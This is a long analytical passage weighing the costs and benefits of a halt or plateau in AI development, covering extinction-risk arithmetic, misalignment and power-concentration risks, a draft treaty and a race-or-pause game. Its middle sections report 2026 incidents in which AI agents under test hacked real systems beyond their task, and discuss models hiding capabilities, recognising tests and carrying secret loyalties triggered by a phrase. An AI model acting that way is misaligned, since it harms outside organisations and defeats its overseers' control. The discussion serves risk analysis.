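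Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks the risk of not restarting for an extremely long time is low. If advanced AI is as good as its supporters believe, people probably won't forget about it. She compares those who fear a permanent stop to someone on fire who won't let the flames be put out for fear of never being warm again. She also thinks these people trust present society too much, and future societies too little, to make this decision. An AI plateau supports her point about forgetting, because the research would still be on record and people would still use existing systems every day.

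Her argument is weaker against Bostrom's hesitant leaders, who remember superintelligence and still put it off. But her point about trust affects what *q* should include. Later generations may learn more about the danger and refuse to go ahead because it is still too great. Then an earlier launch would probably have gone badly too, and their refusal is not a mistake. The worrying cases are those where a restart would be safe enough but never happens, and these are less likely than permanent halts overall.

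Barnett's "considerable" chance of permanence could easily be above 14 percent, and the low risk that Grace expects could easily be below it. For someone who puts the present risk at 20 percent, the conclusion could therefore depend on which of them is right. For someone who puts it at 90 percent, it probably would not, because even a considerable chance of permanence is likely to be below 80 percent.

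A pause can also include conditions for resuming. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a plan in which a leading company stops its work on capabilities and resumes training if others do not follow. Its staff would move to safety research and products instead of losing their jobs, so the company would keep its skills and much of its income. Irving admits that getting companies to promise this is not straightforwardly easier than getting them to promise an unconditional pause, because they would have to act on ambiguous evidence about their rivals. Under Lifland's plan for an American pause, the United States would similarly resume if talks with China failed.

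Both plans call for a restart if others refuse to stop. If everyone does stop, some other rule has to end the pause. An expiry date might help, because the pause would then end unless countries agreed to extend it.

### Does a vast future need transformative AI?

The calculation gives a permanent plateau no value because it assumes that humanity cannot have a vast future without transformative AI. The usual reason is that some problems may be too hard for people and existing AI, such as travelling between stars, running settlements light years apart and preventing every disaster that could destroy civilisation. That may be right, but scientists would continue to make discoveries with the AI systems they had. On the reasoning of *Astronomical Waste*, it hardly matters if they are slow, because taking an extra 10,000 years to reach the stars would use up only a thousandth of a percent of a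 billion-year future.

Surviving for 10,000 years is harder. The chance of lasting that long is about 1 in 22,000 if the annual risk of catastrophe is 0.1 percent, and 37 percent if the annual risk is 0.01 percent. To have a good chance of a vast future, a plateau society would therefore have to reduce its annual risk to much less than 0.1 percent without help from transformative AI.

Let *v* be the value of a permanent plateau as a share of the value of success. Stopping is then worth

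(1 − *h*) × [(1 − *q*) × (1 − *p*′) + *q* × *v*]

If humanity had a one in ten chance of an equally vast future without transformative AI, *v* would be at least 0.1, and the limit on *q* in the main example would rise only from 14 to 16 percent. With even odds, *v* would be 0.5 and the limit about 30 percent. If *v* were above 0.82, stopping would be better even if it were certain to be permanent.

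### Do possible people count?

The 10^30 lives matter only if we count people who may never exist. On a person-affecting view, nobody loses anything by never being born. Bostrom points out that this view can exclude nearly all future people, not just those whom extinction would prevent from being born. A large enough change in policy affects who has children and when, so different people are born, and none of them is worse off than they would otherwise have been.

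On this view, extinction would take perhaps 40 years of life from each living person. In his 2003 paper, Bostrom compares that loss to poverty, hunger and disease. A permanent plateau would deprive the same people of whatever extra years and better lives transformative AI would have given them. The 97 percent cutoff comes from comparing these two losses.

Bostrom argues that the loss to living people could still be astronomical if some of them survived long enough to share in the settlement of space. In 2003, he thought it unwise to put the chance of the necessary breakthroughs below 1 percent. But the loss to each person would be that large only if vast resources kept improving that person's life. Bostrom concedes that Bill Gates does not seem dramatically better off than many people with much less money. He hopes that advanced technology would offer better things to buy, such as greater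 mental powers and an indefinitely long life.

People can also count possible lives without giving every additional life full weight. Bostrom's argument requires only that a significant part of value keep growing with the number of good lives. If all value grew with the logarithm of that number instead, a plateau with 10^13 lives would be worth 13/30, or 43 percent, of a success with 10^30 lives. The limit on *q* would then be about 26 percent. Extinction is terrible on almost any moral view, but a permanent plateau is nearly as bad only on views that give enormous weight to very large numbers of lives.

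### How long and how good would the future be?

The philosopher David Thorstad challenges the idea that the future is long enough for reducing extinction risk to have astronomical value. According to the *Summary* of his paper *High risk, low reward*, he discounts the value of each century by the chance that humanity has already died out. Suppose every century is worth 1 and has the same risk *r* of extinction, which wipes out that century's value too. The expected value of the future is then (1 − *r*)/*r*. Removing all of this century's risk raises it to 1/*r*, a gain of one century's value. The expected value rises from 4 to 5 if the risk is 20 percent a century, and from 99 to 100 if it is 1 percent. The gain is the same because a higher risk leaves more to remove this century but also makes humanity more likely to die out soon afterwards.

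This weakens both the longtermist case for caution and the case against a permanent plateau. If the risk stayed at 1 percent a century even after success, humanity would have about a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting another 100,000 years, and practically no chance of lasting a billion. Success might make each century better without adding many more. If it made each century twice as good, *v* would again be 0.5 and the limit on *q* about 30 percent.

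The stakes become astronomical again if success makes humanity almost perfectly safe. An average future of a billion years requires a risk of about one in ten million per century. Bostrom expects an aligned superintelligence to help prevent wars and counter new biological weapons, and a single disaster would be unlikely to destroy settlements around many stars. These are good reasons to expect a lower risk, but one in ten million is very low, and nobody has evidence that any civilisation could achieve it.

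The value of a long future also depends on how good the lives in it are. Bostrom assumes they would be worth living, because a civilisation able to settle the supercluster could probably provide decent conditions, but it might not choose to. A less valuable future does not by itself change the limit on *q*, though, because it reduces the value of early and late success by the same proportion.

The limit does change if waiting could make the future better or worse. If people used the plateau to build better institutions that made a later success worth 10 percent more, the limit in the main example would rise from 14 to 22 percent. If a vast future would on average be worse than no future, people should hope that the plateau never ends.

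### How discounting changes the result

Utilitarians commonly refuse to give a life less weight just because it comes later. Bostrom adds that his argument still holds with some discounting, but the ten-million-year delay is justified only if the discount rate is almost zero. With a yearly discount rate *d* and a steady flow of value after success, a delay of *t* years loses a share 1 − e^(−*dt*) of the total value. At a rate of 0.1 percent, removing one percentage point of risk justifies a delay of ten years. At 1 percent it justifies one year, and at 3 percent about four months.

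Discounting also shrinks the loss from a permanent plateau. At 3 percent a year, a population living a thousand years from now would have to be about 10^13 times as large as today's to count for as much. Even near the speed of light, ships would need millions of years to reach most of the supercluster's stars. At a rate of a thousandth of a percent, people living ten million years from now would have a weight of e^(−100), which is too small for any of Bostrom's population estimates to offset. Someone who discounts even that little should judge a permanent plateau mainly by what humanity would lose long before it could settle other galaxies. At 3 percent, the loss consists mostly of the longer lives and higher incomes that the next few generations would miss.

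## How far a plateau lowers the risk of misaligned AI

A plateau lowers the risk that misaligned AI causes a catastrophe. The size of the reduction depends on how dangerous transformative AI would be and on how much danger remains from the systems already in use. Experts disagree widely about transformative AI, with views ranging from almost harmless to almost certainly fatal.

### What a misalignment catastrophe requires

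METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examines whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had the means, motive and opportunity to slip out of human control. A catastrophe requires all three on a much larger scale. A system must have harmful aims and the ability to act on them, and the people overseeing it must fail to stop it.

Let *a* be the probability that a system has such aims, *b* the probability that it could then carry them out, and *c* the probability that people would fail to stop it. The risk is

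*a* × *b* × *c*

Suppose *a* is 20 percent and *c* is 50 percent. If *b*, the chance that a system is able to carry out a catastrophic plan, is 1 percent for current systems, the risk is 0.1 percent. If *b* is 80 percent for a superintelligence, the risk is 8 percent. A plateau keeps *b* low while it lasts, but *b* rises again when development resumes. A superintelligence built then carries a risk of 2 percent if researchers have halved both *a* and *c*, and still 8 percent if they have reduced neither.

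### Why the risk looks low today

In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the misalignment risk from its own models from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Three METR researchers reviewed Anthropic's reasoning in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because safeguards or alignment training worked well. They found Anthropic's evidence far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

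The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked publication, though it removed nothing. METR had reached a similar verdict on a different danger in May, judging that an earlier Anthropic model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research (METR, 2026). METR thought Anthropic's own evidence was inadequate, but agreed with its conclusion because other evidence showed that the model could not automate research.

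If limited capability is what keeps the risk of misaligned AI low, the risk should stay low for as long as capability stays where it is, even if safeguards are poor. But the main protection would disappear once capability rises, which counts against ending the plateau soon.

However, nobody knows exactly how limited the models are. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists several ways its assessment could be wrong. Models might have stronger hidden capabilities than Anthropic believes, recognise tests more often than it believes, or be misaligned only in situations that testers have not found. Capabilities and behaviour might also change suddenly as models grow. A plateau removes only this last danger, but it gives researchers years to look for the other problems in the same models.

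The margin of safety may also be thin. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) again rated the catastrophic risk from the July models as low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The low rating therefore may not apply to a higher plateau, such as the British "Slow Burn" scenario.

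Gan's model gives a rough estimate of the risk that would remain on a plateau. When AI can fully automate software engineering, a capability level somewhat above that of late 2026, just operating the systems carries a catastrophe risk of about 0.24 percent a month. If capability stopped there and safety knowledge stopped improving, the risk over ten years would be about 25 percent. If safety research instead continued at its usual rate, the total risk over all future time would be under 3 percent.

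These figures depend on the AI Futures Project's 75 percent estimate of takeoff risk, the 18 months of full-speed development in Gan's model, and Gan's assumption that half of the danger comes from operating models rather than building stronger ones. If the takeoff risk is 25 percent instead, the ten-year figure without safety progress falls to about 6 percent. In either case, the plateau is much safer if safety research continues.

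### Misbehaving agents in 2026

Several incidents in 2026 showed that current systems can cause harm that nobody asked for. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reported that an OpenAI agent under test hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, in July, and that OpenAI later said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had a similar experience when it asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and its cyber safeguards were switched off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations.

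Anthropic also found four cases in which its models broke into real systems during tests by an outside partner. The partner had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the four cases. It then scanned roughly 481 million and found no other case as severe (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026).

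Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames these break-ins and the British incident on weak operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. All three conditions for a catastrophe were therefore present on a small scale. The agents acted harmfully, they could break into some systems, and their overseers did not stop them in time. None of the agents came close to being able to threaten civilisation. The tests also ran without the safeguards on Anthropic's released models, so the figure of 9 in 43 is weak evidence of how often agents misbehave in ordinary use.

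Wider use would still increase the number of incidents. Suppose agents carry out a billion tasks a day and one in 100 million leads to a serious break-in, which makes ten break-ins a day. If use grows tenfold, the failure rate has to fall by 90% to keep that number constant.

Many small incidents do not necessarily add up to a catastrophe, because most happen separately and people can repair the damage. But millions of agents may be copies of the same model, so a situation that makes one misbehave could affect all of them at once. During a plateau, companies may also give agents more access to bank accounts, power grids and the AI laboratories' own computers, which raises *b* even if the models get no smarter.

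During a plateau, time also lowers the risk, because each incident teaches developers something about models that will still be in use next year. The British institute, for example, no longer gives models internet access by default in its cyber tests. Without a plateau, developers may replace models before anyone has understood their faults.

### How large is the risk that a plateau avoids?

Most published estimates of the danger from transformative AI are personal judgments, and they cover different events. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 researchers who had published in leading AI outlets. Their median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question, and the mean was above 10 percent. Their expertise in AI does not make them good at predicting its effects on civilisation. Jones calls his own baseline of 1 percent relatively conservative.

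In 2022, the forecasting group Samotsvety gave a 25 percent chance that misaligned AI would take over by 2100, a figure Gan cites alongside the survey. The AI Futures Project's 75 percent is also a judgment, but it applies to a much narrower case, the 18-month takeoff at full speed. For the same stage of development, the project expects a risk of about 40 percent if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it.

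Yudkowsky and Soares, who both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), base their near-certainty on an argument that MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) sets out step by step. It holds that AI will not stop at human level, partly because transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire and developers can keep adding hardware. It also holds that superintelligent AI will very likely pursue goals, that these will very likely be the wrong ones, and that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal.

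If each step in a four-step argument had a 90 percent chance of being right, given the ones before it, the conclusion would have a 66 percent chance. For the conclusion to reach 99 percent, each step would need about 99.7 percent. MIRI also limits its conclusion to AI built with anything like present methods and understanding. A long plateau that produced much better methods could therefore lower the risk a great deal, even if MIRI is right about present methods.

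At the other extreme, sceptics such as Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, put the risk near zero. They reason that the drive to dominate is a product of evolution, and that machines will lack it unless people build it in. The incidents of 2026 weaken this argument somewhat, because the agents did harm to complete a narrow task, with no apparent wish for power. But an agent that cheats to finish a task is still very far from one that would destroy humanity, and sceptics can fairly ask for evidence that the first leads to the second.

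Even one expert's figures can vary widely. MIRI quotes AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton as saying he would tell governments there is a 10 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years. Hinton has also said he actually thinks the existential threat is above 50 percent.

The table shows how much these differences matter for a temporary plateau. The calculations use each figure as the risk of launching superintelligence now, although most were not meant as estimates of that risk, and have the risk fall by an assumed 5 percent a year. The last column uses Binder's rule for the survival of humanity, with a 0.1 percent yearly chance of extinction from another cause. In the first row, 99 percent stands for near-certainty.

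| Risk of launching now | Source of a similar figure | Best wait for people alive today | Best wait for humanity's survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Yudkowsky and Soares | 22 years | 78 years |
| 75% | AI Futures Project | 17 years | 73 years |
| 25% | Samotsvety | None | 51 years |
| 10% | Researcher survey, higher median | None | 33 years |
| 5% | Researcher survey, lower median | None | 19 years |
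| 1% | Jones | None | None |

Even the typical researcher's estimate of the risk justifies a plateau of decades for people who care mainly about humanity's survival, but at this rate of safety progress it justifies no plateau for people who care only about their own generation. A sceptic who puts the risk near zero should see almost no safety benefit in either case.

A permanent plateau avoids all of the transition risk, but its value still depends on how large that risk is estimated to be. Compared with the improving plateau, going ahead is better only if the risk is below 17 percent. The survey medians are below that cutoff, while the estimates of 25 and 75 percent are above it. Bostrom's cutoff is 97 percent, and only Yudkowsky and Soares, who are nearly certain of catastrophe, put the risk higher.

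People could also reduce some of the risk without a plateau. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that shifts computing power from customers to safety early on, without delaying its stronger models. This lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent in the baseline, and from 25 to 14 percent in a case where the initial danger is smaller. If that alternative is realistic, the baseline risk that a permanent plateau avoids should be counted as 51 percent, not 75.

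### Overhang

Chips and algorithms may keep improving during a halt, so capability could jump when it ends. This accumulated potential is called an overhang.

Gan's first model shows how large the effect might be. He represents the AI Futures Project's 40 percent scenario as a one-year pause at the start of the takeoff, during which safety research continues and computing power stands still. If computing power instead kept doubling every six months, as it does in the rest of the model, it would quadruple during the pause. A laboratory that then devoted its usual half to capability research would do that research twice as fast. The takeoff would last about 11 months instead of 18, so a year's pause would delay the final system by only about five months.

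The faster takeoff also leaves less time to learn about safety during it. For a one-year pause, Gan's equations then give a risk of about 52 percent with the overhang and 40 percent without it, compared with 75 percent with no pause. For a two-year pause, the risk is about 28 percent with the overhang and 18 percent without it. The overhang therefore cancels about a third of the benefit of a one-year pause and less than a fifth of the benefit of a two-year pause.

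The model may be too optimistic. In it, safety lessons carry over fully to much stronger AI systems, and faster progress has the advantage of shortening people's exposure to each dangerous system. Many people who worry about overhang fear instead that a sudden jump in capabilities would leave no time to notice problems and react.

When the halt ends, though, a laboratory could keep to the original pace and put its spare computing power into safety, as in Gan's plan, rather than use all its chips to go faster. Competition makes this harder. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect slower American development to slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy or steal. If they are right, the United States could restart more gradually without losing its lead.

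Governments could also limit the chips themselves. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that doubles as a policy proposal, countries delay superintelligence until 2040 under an international agreement on computing power. Even without such limits, fewer new chips would accumulate if investment collapsed as wolajacy predicts. More would accumulate under a halt that keeps AI companies profitable. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose capping the share of computing power that goes to capability research at 15 percent and moving the rest to customers, safety research and other uses. They estimate that this would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year, but they think that is most likely too little to prevent an AI takeover. Because the chips would still be there if the cap lapsed, Larsen and Dean want governments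 to use the year to agree on something more durable.

Algorithmic progress is harder to control, but testing a new idea often takes large experiments, so a halt that prevents them should slow that progress too.

If a technical limit causes the plateau, the size of the overhang depends on the limit. If the limit is the supply of chips or electricity, little unused potential builds up. If developers lack some crucial idea, extra chips do not help until somebody has it, and then the jump in capabilities could be as large as after a deliberate halt. The jump would also come without warning, whereas governments that end a deliberate halt can choose the date and prepare for it.

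## How far a plateau lowers the risk of concentrated power

A plateau also lowers the risk that a few people use AI to take control. Rulers and company owners have always needed other people to fight, keep records and do other work, and those people can refuse. AI that stays near its late-2026 level cannot replace most of them. But rulers and owners can already use it to watch these people, and governments that enforce a plateau need new powers, which could also concentrate control. This benefit is therefore less certain than the protection against misaligned AI.

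The risk of concentrated power can still change the result of the comparison. Suppose superintelligence has a 10 percent chance of escaping human control and, if it does not escape, a 10 percent chance of leaving a small group permanently in power. If both outcomes are equally bad, the total risk is 19 percent, which is above the 17 percent cutoff for the improving plateau even though the risk of misalignment alone is below it. If a lasting tyranny is only half as bad as extinction, the total is equivalent to a 14.5 percent risk of extinction, which is below the cutoff. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the chance of tyranny, so these figures only show how much it could matter.

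### Replacing soldiers and officials

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe how a small group could seize a state, even an established democracy. It could replace soldiers and officials with AI that obeys only the group's leader, build secret loyalties into AI that other people will use, or keep the most powerful systems to itself.

As MacAskill and Moorhouse note in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, even dictators depend on supporters to run the state and put down revolts, and these supporters can turn against them. To replace these supporters, a ruler would need machines that patrol, fight, repair one another and run ministries for months with little help. Plateau-level systems are far from able to do this, because running an army or a tax office is much longer and messier work than the software tasks they do well.

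Automating weapons may take less capable AI than automating administration. MacAskill and Moorhouse write that engineers can already build winged drones the size of a bumblebee, and that one large aircraft hangar could hold a lethal insect-sized drone for every person on Earth. They expect armies of that size only after much stronger AI has transformed industry. If AI plateaued before then, a ruler might need fewer soldiers willing to fire on a crowd, but people would still have to build, charge and load the drones.

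Partly automated forces bring another danger, because someone who gains control of their software, by hacking it or through instructions an insider has planted, can command them without persuading any soldiers. After the break-ins by AI agents in 2026, it seems possible that existing AI would be enough for this kind of coup if armed forces put enough weapons under software control. A plateau does not prevent them from doing so.

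### Secret loyalties

An AI system with a secret loyalty serves one person or group while appearing to serve its users. An insider at an AI company could probably train a crude version into today's models, such as one that follows hidden instructions when it sees a certain phrase. But to carry out a coup, the system would have to pass security tests, recognise the right moment, coordinate with its copies and then follow a long plan, and it would already need to be running weapons or government offices. Plateau-level systems are probably too unreliable to do all this.

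Inspectors would also have years to look for hidden loyalties in AI models. But governments and companies may use the same models in thousands of offices, so a loyalty that inspectors missed in one model would be present in every office that used it.

### A decisive lead

A company or country could also dominate others because its AI makes it richer and stronger faster than they can respond. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this with an economy whose growth keeps speeding up, so that output at time *t* is e^(*t*²). If one group is one unit of time ahead of another, its economy is about 20 times the size of the other's at *t* = 1 and about 150 times at *t* = 2. With steady growth of 3 percent a year, an economy with a one-year lead stays 3 percent larger.

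Growth that keeps accelerating requires AI that automates most of research and industry, which plateau-level systems cannot do. A plateau blocks this kind of growth as a route to concentrated power more completely than it blocks any other route.

A plateau that prevents anyone from building unbeatable AI also removes a motive for war. In Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues that a government that saw a rival close to building such AI would want to seize or destroy it first.

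### Gradual disempowerment

People could lose power without a coup. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that states, markets and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people's work. A government funded by taxes on AI profits instead of wages has much less reason to look after its citizens. Companies that replace their workers can spend the extra profit on changing laws and public opinion, which makes it easier to replace more workers. All this can happen without a sudden jump in capability or an AI that seeks power.

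Gradual disempowerment requires AI that outcompetes people at nearly everything. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of it for assuming uninterrupted technological progress, which a plateau by definition rules out. According to Kulveit and colleagues, pay for labour has made up around 60 percent of US output for over a century. If existing AI eventually came to do a quarter of paid work, and its owners received all the pay for that work, labour's share would fall to 45 percent. Workers would lose a good deal of influence, but a general strike could still stop the economy.

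Kulveit and colleagues distinguish this relative loss of influence, which people can suffer while getting richer, from an absolute loss, in which AI systems outbid people for land and energy until many people cannot meet basic needs. A plateau could bring some relative loss but probably no absolute loss.

The effect of a plateau also depends on how long people expect it to last. People invest less in skills that they expect AI to take over, which makes it easier for AI to replace them. They would have good reason to learn those skills again if they believed a plateau would last, but they might not bother if they expected it to end in five years.

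### What existing AI already gives to rulers and companies

AI needs much less capability to watch people than to replace them. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that AI already does video surveillance and that developers are testing it for lie detection. Language models can also read messages and transcribe calls, which used to take many hours of human work. If an officer can follow 20 people alone, and software then does 95 percent of the work, the officer can follow 400.

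On a plateau, a ruler would still need officers to make arrests and soldiers to obey orders. But people would find it harder to withdraw their cooperation, because they usually have to organise before they can refuse together, and surveillance helps a ruler find them while they are still few.

Automated propaganda does not need better AI either. A government can already use a model to write a different message for every citizen, though it is much less clear how many people these messages persuade. In his essay for Keep The Future Human, Aguirre lists surveillance, manipulation and private concentration of power among the dangers of advanced AI, and says existing systems already cause many of these harms. He does not measure the harms, so his list is better evidence that they exist than of how large they are.

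The market for AI chips would stay concentrated too. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, report that Nvidia designs the vast majority of these chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors inside them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of a machine needed to make those processors. None of these positions depends on AI getting better. The companies that build models are less secure, because rivals can catch up once the best model stops improving.

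### How the cause of the plateau changes who holds power

A technical limit spreads power among developers. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that if both countries paused, others would probably need a couple of years to catch up. A technical plateau of three years could therefore erase every current lead. No group would then have AI that its rivals lacked, but every government would have good surveillance tools, and criminals would have strong open models.

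If investors withdraw, power could become more or less concentrated. Rivals would still catch up with the best models, but weaker companies would fail, and the richest firms and governments could buy the failed companies' chips and hire their staff cheaply.

A deliberate plateau is different because people would know how to build stronger AI, or at least how to try, so somebody would need enough power to stop them.

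### What a treaty would have to control

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at MIRI shows how much power maintaining a plateau might take. It would halt progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades, while people kept using existing AI. It would mainly limit the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model and the number of AI chips in one place.

| Activity | Rule in the draft treaty |
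|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10^24 operations | Banned |
| Training a new model with 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Only with approval from US and Chinese inspectors |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 operations | Banned |
| Keeping more than 16 top AI chips (Nvidia H100s or the equivalent) together | Only in declared and monitored facilities |
| Research on better general training methods or better AI chips | Banned or monitored |
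| Research on medical AI and other specialised uses | Allowed |

Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would take about a week to reach the lower training limit and two years to reach the upper one, so hobbyists would be unlikely to break the rules by accident.

Scher and colleagues regret having to restrict research but consider it necessary. The number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling about threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and anyone with 16 chips could then train it in a week without needing permission. Eventually governments would have to monitor home computers.

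Inspectors and cameras would monitor how data centres use their chips, and the treaty's governing council might be able to switch chips off remotely. American and Chinese officials would interview AI researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Monitoring researchers this way may be practical, since Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff. Treaty members would also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

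The November 2025 draft proposes a halt before AI can do much AI research by itself. It warns that after that point, governments would also have to check what people do with existing models, which requires more invasive measures. AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic by October 2026, so a halt at the late-2026 level would probably need more surveillance than the draft describes.

### Who could abuse these powers

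The United States and China would be the council's first members. They would decide by consensus, and each could veto decisions by the treaty's technical staff. Other countries could suggest amendments, but the council would not have to adopt them. Surprise inspections would also need consensus, so only the United States and China could block inspections on their own territory. Each would still use satellites and spies to check on the other.

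The council would also have to approve every sale of equipment for making AI chips, so it could stop other countries from building their own chip industries. The treaty would keep any one country from gaining a decisive lead, but it could make two countries' advantage permanent.

The treaty's provisions on force are even easier to abuse. As a last resort, any member could sabotage, seize or bomb facilities if it had credible evidence of work towards superintelligence. The draft presumes that anyone who breaks the training limits without permission is pursuing superintelligence. The attacker would have to explain itself publicly and could not use the attack to force regime change or take territory. The council would review the attack afterwards, but because it decides by consensus, the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself. A country that left the treaty would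 have to give up its large chip clusters and could still become a target.

Governments could misuse the treaty at home as well. A list of AI researchers and their employers would help an official who wanted to silence critical researchers, and the treaty's director could widen the definition of restricted research for 30 days without asking the council. Some companies would also gain. In mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models exceeded the new training limit. Their owners could keep using them, but no newcomer could legally train a rival on that scale. This advantage is less valuable, however, because several of the models are open-weight.

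Scher and colleagues accept that their proposed treaty creates some risk of authoritarian abuse, though they note that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict exports of dangerous technology. They think the present course is worse because, without a halt, they expect perhaps one to ten people to control the first superintelligence. This comparison is persuasive if superintelligence is near and its makers can control it. If nobody can control it, nobody gains that power, and the case for the treaty has to rest on the risk of misalignment.

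The risk from enforcing a halt also grows with its length. If enforcement had a 0.5 percent chance each year of producing a lasting tyranny, the total risk would reach 9.5 percent after 20 years, almost as much as the 10 percent assumed earlier for superintelligence. Chip inspections alone are unlikely to be that dangerous, but they might be if combined with AI surveillance and a right to attack other countries.

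### Would a halt hand the lead to a rival or the military?

Many critics think a halt would simply move power to whoever ignored it. The American Enterprise Institute argues that an American halt would "hand an enormous advantage to China", and cites a plan by the Chinese company Alibaba to spend more than $53 billion on the way to superintelligence. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) quotes this objection before answering it. The objection is strong against a long halt by one country, since a lead of about six months would soon be gone, but much weaker against a halt that China also joins.

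The shift to military projects that Bostrom fears would also concentrate power. If a government exempts its armed forces from a halt, AI research may move to places with less public oversight and more interest in weapons, which would make a coup easier. Bostrom thinks a well-verified international ban could avoid some of this, but he, like Belrose, sees a risk that enforcing it would lead to global tyranny.

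The MIRI draft does not fully avoid the problem, because it allows lighter inspections at sensitive military sites. Inspectors would have the least access at the sites where a secret programme would do most to concentrate power.

### When a halt is in a country's own interest

Roussel and colleagues use a simple game to challenge the belief that every country is better off racing. Two states each choose to race or pause. A state gets 1 if it builds superintelligence safely and 1 − *W* if its rival does, where *W* is the advantage of winning. If the winner loses control of its system, both states get −*C*. Racing makes a state more likely to win, but a state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of losing control, compared with zero for a state that pauses and wins.

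Suppose the states are equally capable, the winner takes everything (*W* = 1), and losing control is five times as bad as winning is good (*C* = 5). In the paper's setting with low uncertainty about the technology, a state that races while its rival pauses raises its chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent. The table gives one state's expected payoffs.

| This state's choice | Rival pauses | Rival races |
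|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0.50 | −0.43 |
| Race | 0.08 | −0.33 |

Each state does best by copying the other, so both pausing and both racing are stable outcomes. Both states prefer pausing together to racing, but neither wants to pause alone. Inspections can help because they let each state check that the other has stopped. The inspection powers that make the MIRI treaty open to abuse could therefore also make a joint halt possible.

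In general, let *P* be a state's chance of winning when both make the same choice, *s* the chance that a racing winner keeps control (0.85), and *B* the strength of the boost from racing (1.5 in this example). A state should pause if its rival pauses when

*C* ≥ *W* × (1 − e^(−*B*)) × (1 − *P*) / (1 − *s*) − 1

and should pause even if its rival races when

*C* ≥ *s* × *W* × (e^*B* − 1) × (1 − *P*) / (1 − *s*) − 1

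| Chance of winning | *C* needed to pause with the rival | *C* needed to pause alone |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.3 | 3.9 |
| 50% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 25% | 2.9 | 13.8 |

By these formulas, a joint pause is easiest between equals, because a weaker state has more to gain from the boost and is harder to persuade. If *C* were 2, two equal states could agree to pause. With the same *C*, if one state had a 75 percent chance of winning, the weaker one would race, and the leader would then race too. A smaller prize also makes a pause easier. If *W* were 0.7, equal states would pause together at a *C* of 0.8.

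In the model, if both states pause, one of them still eventually builds superintelligence, with no risk, so the pause is a temporary plateau with perfect safety research. If the states instead expected a permanent plateau, and valued it no more than losing the race, the *C* needed for a joint pause would rise from 1.6 to 5.7. The model also treats each country as a single player who moves once, while real leaders face elections and domestic rivals and may care more about the next few years.

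Roussel and colleagues believe governments increasingly see losing control of AI as very harmful. They cite public letters, opinion polls, new government safety institutes and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. This is fairly weak evidence of what governments would give up to prevent it, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Two of the paper's authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues concede that competition still dominates, so their model is better evidence that a joint halt could serve both countries' interests than that either government now thinks so.

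## Misuse of the AI that a plateau leaves in the world

If AI development halts, people who want to do harm with existing models will still have access to them. This misuse lowers *V*, the value of staying on the plateau, by an amount that depends on whether misuse grows or shrinks over the years. It favours going ahead only if transformative AI would end it.

### How misuse can grow while capability stands still

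The danger depends on how many people have a system, how many of them try to misuse it and how often they succeed. Suppose a million people have AI that could help with a catastrophic attack, each has a one in ten million chance of trying in a given year, and 1 percent of attempts succeed. The chance of catastrophe is then 0.1 percent a year. If the same AI reaches ten million people, the chance rises to 1 percent, even though the AI is no better. If defenders then cut the success rate to 0.1 percent of attempts, the chance of catastrophe falls back to 0.1 percent a year.

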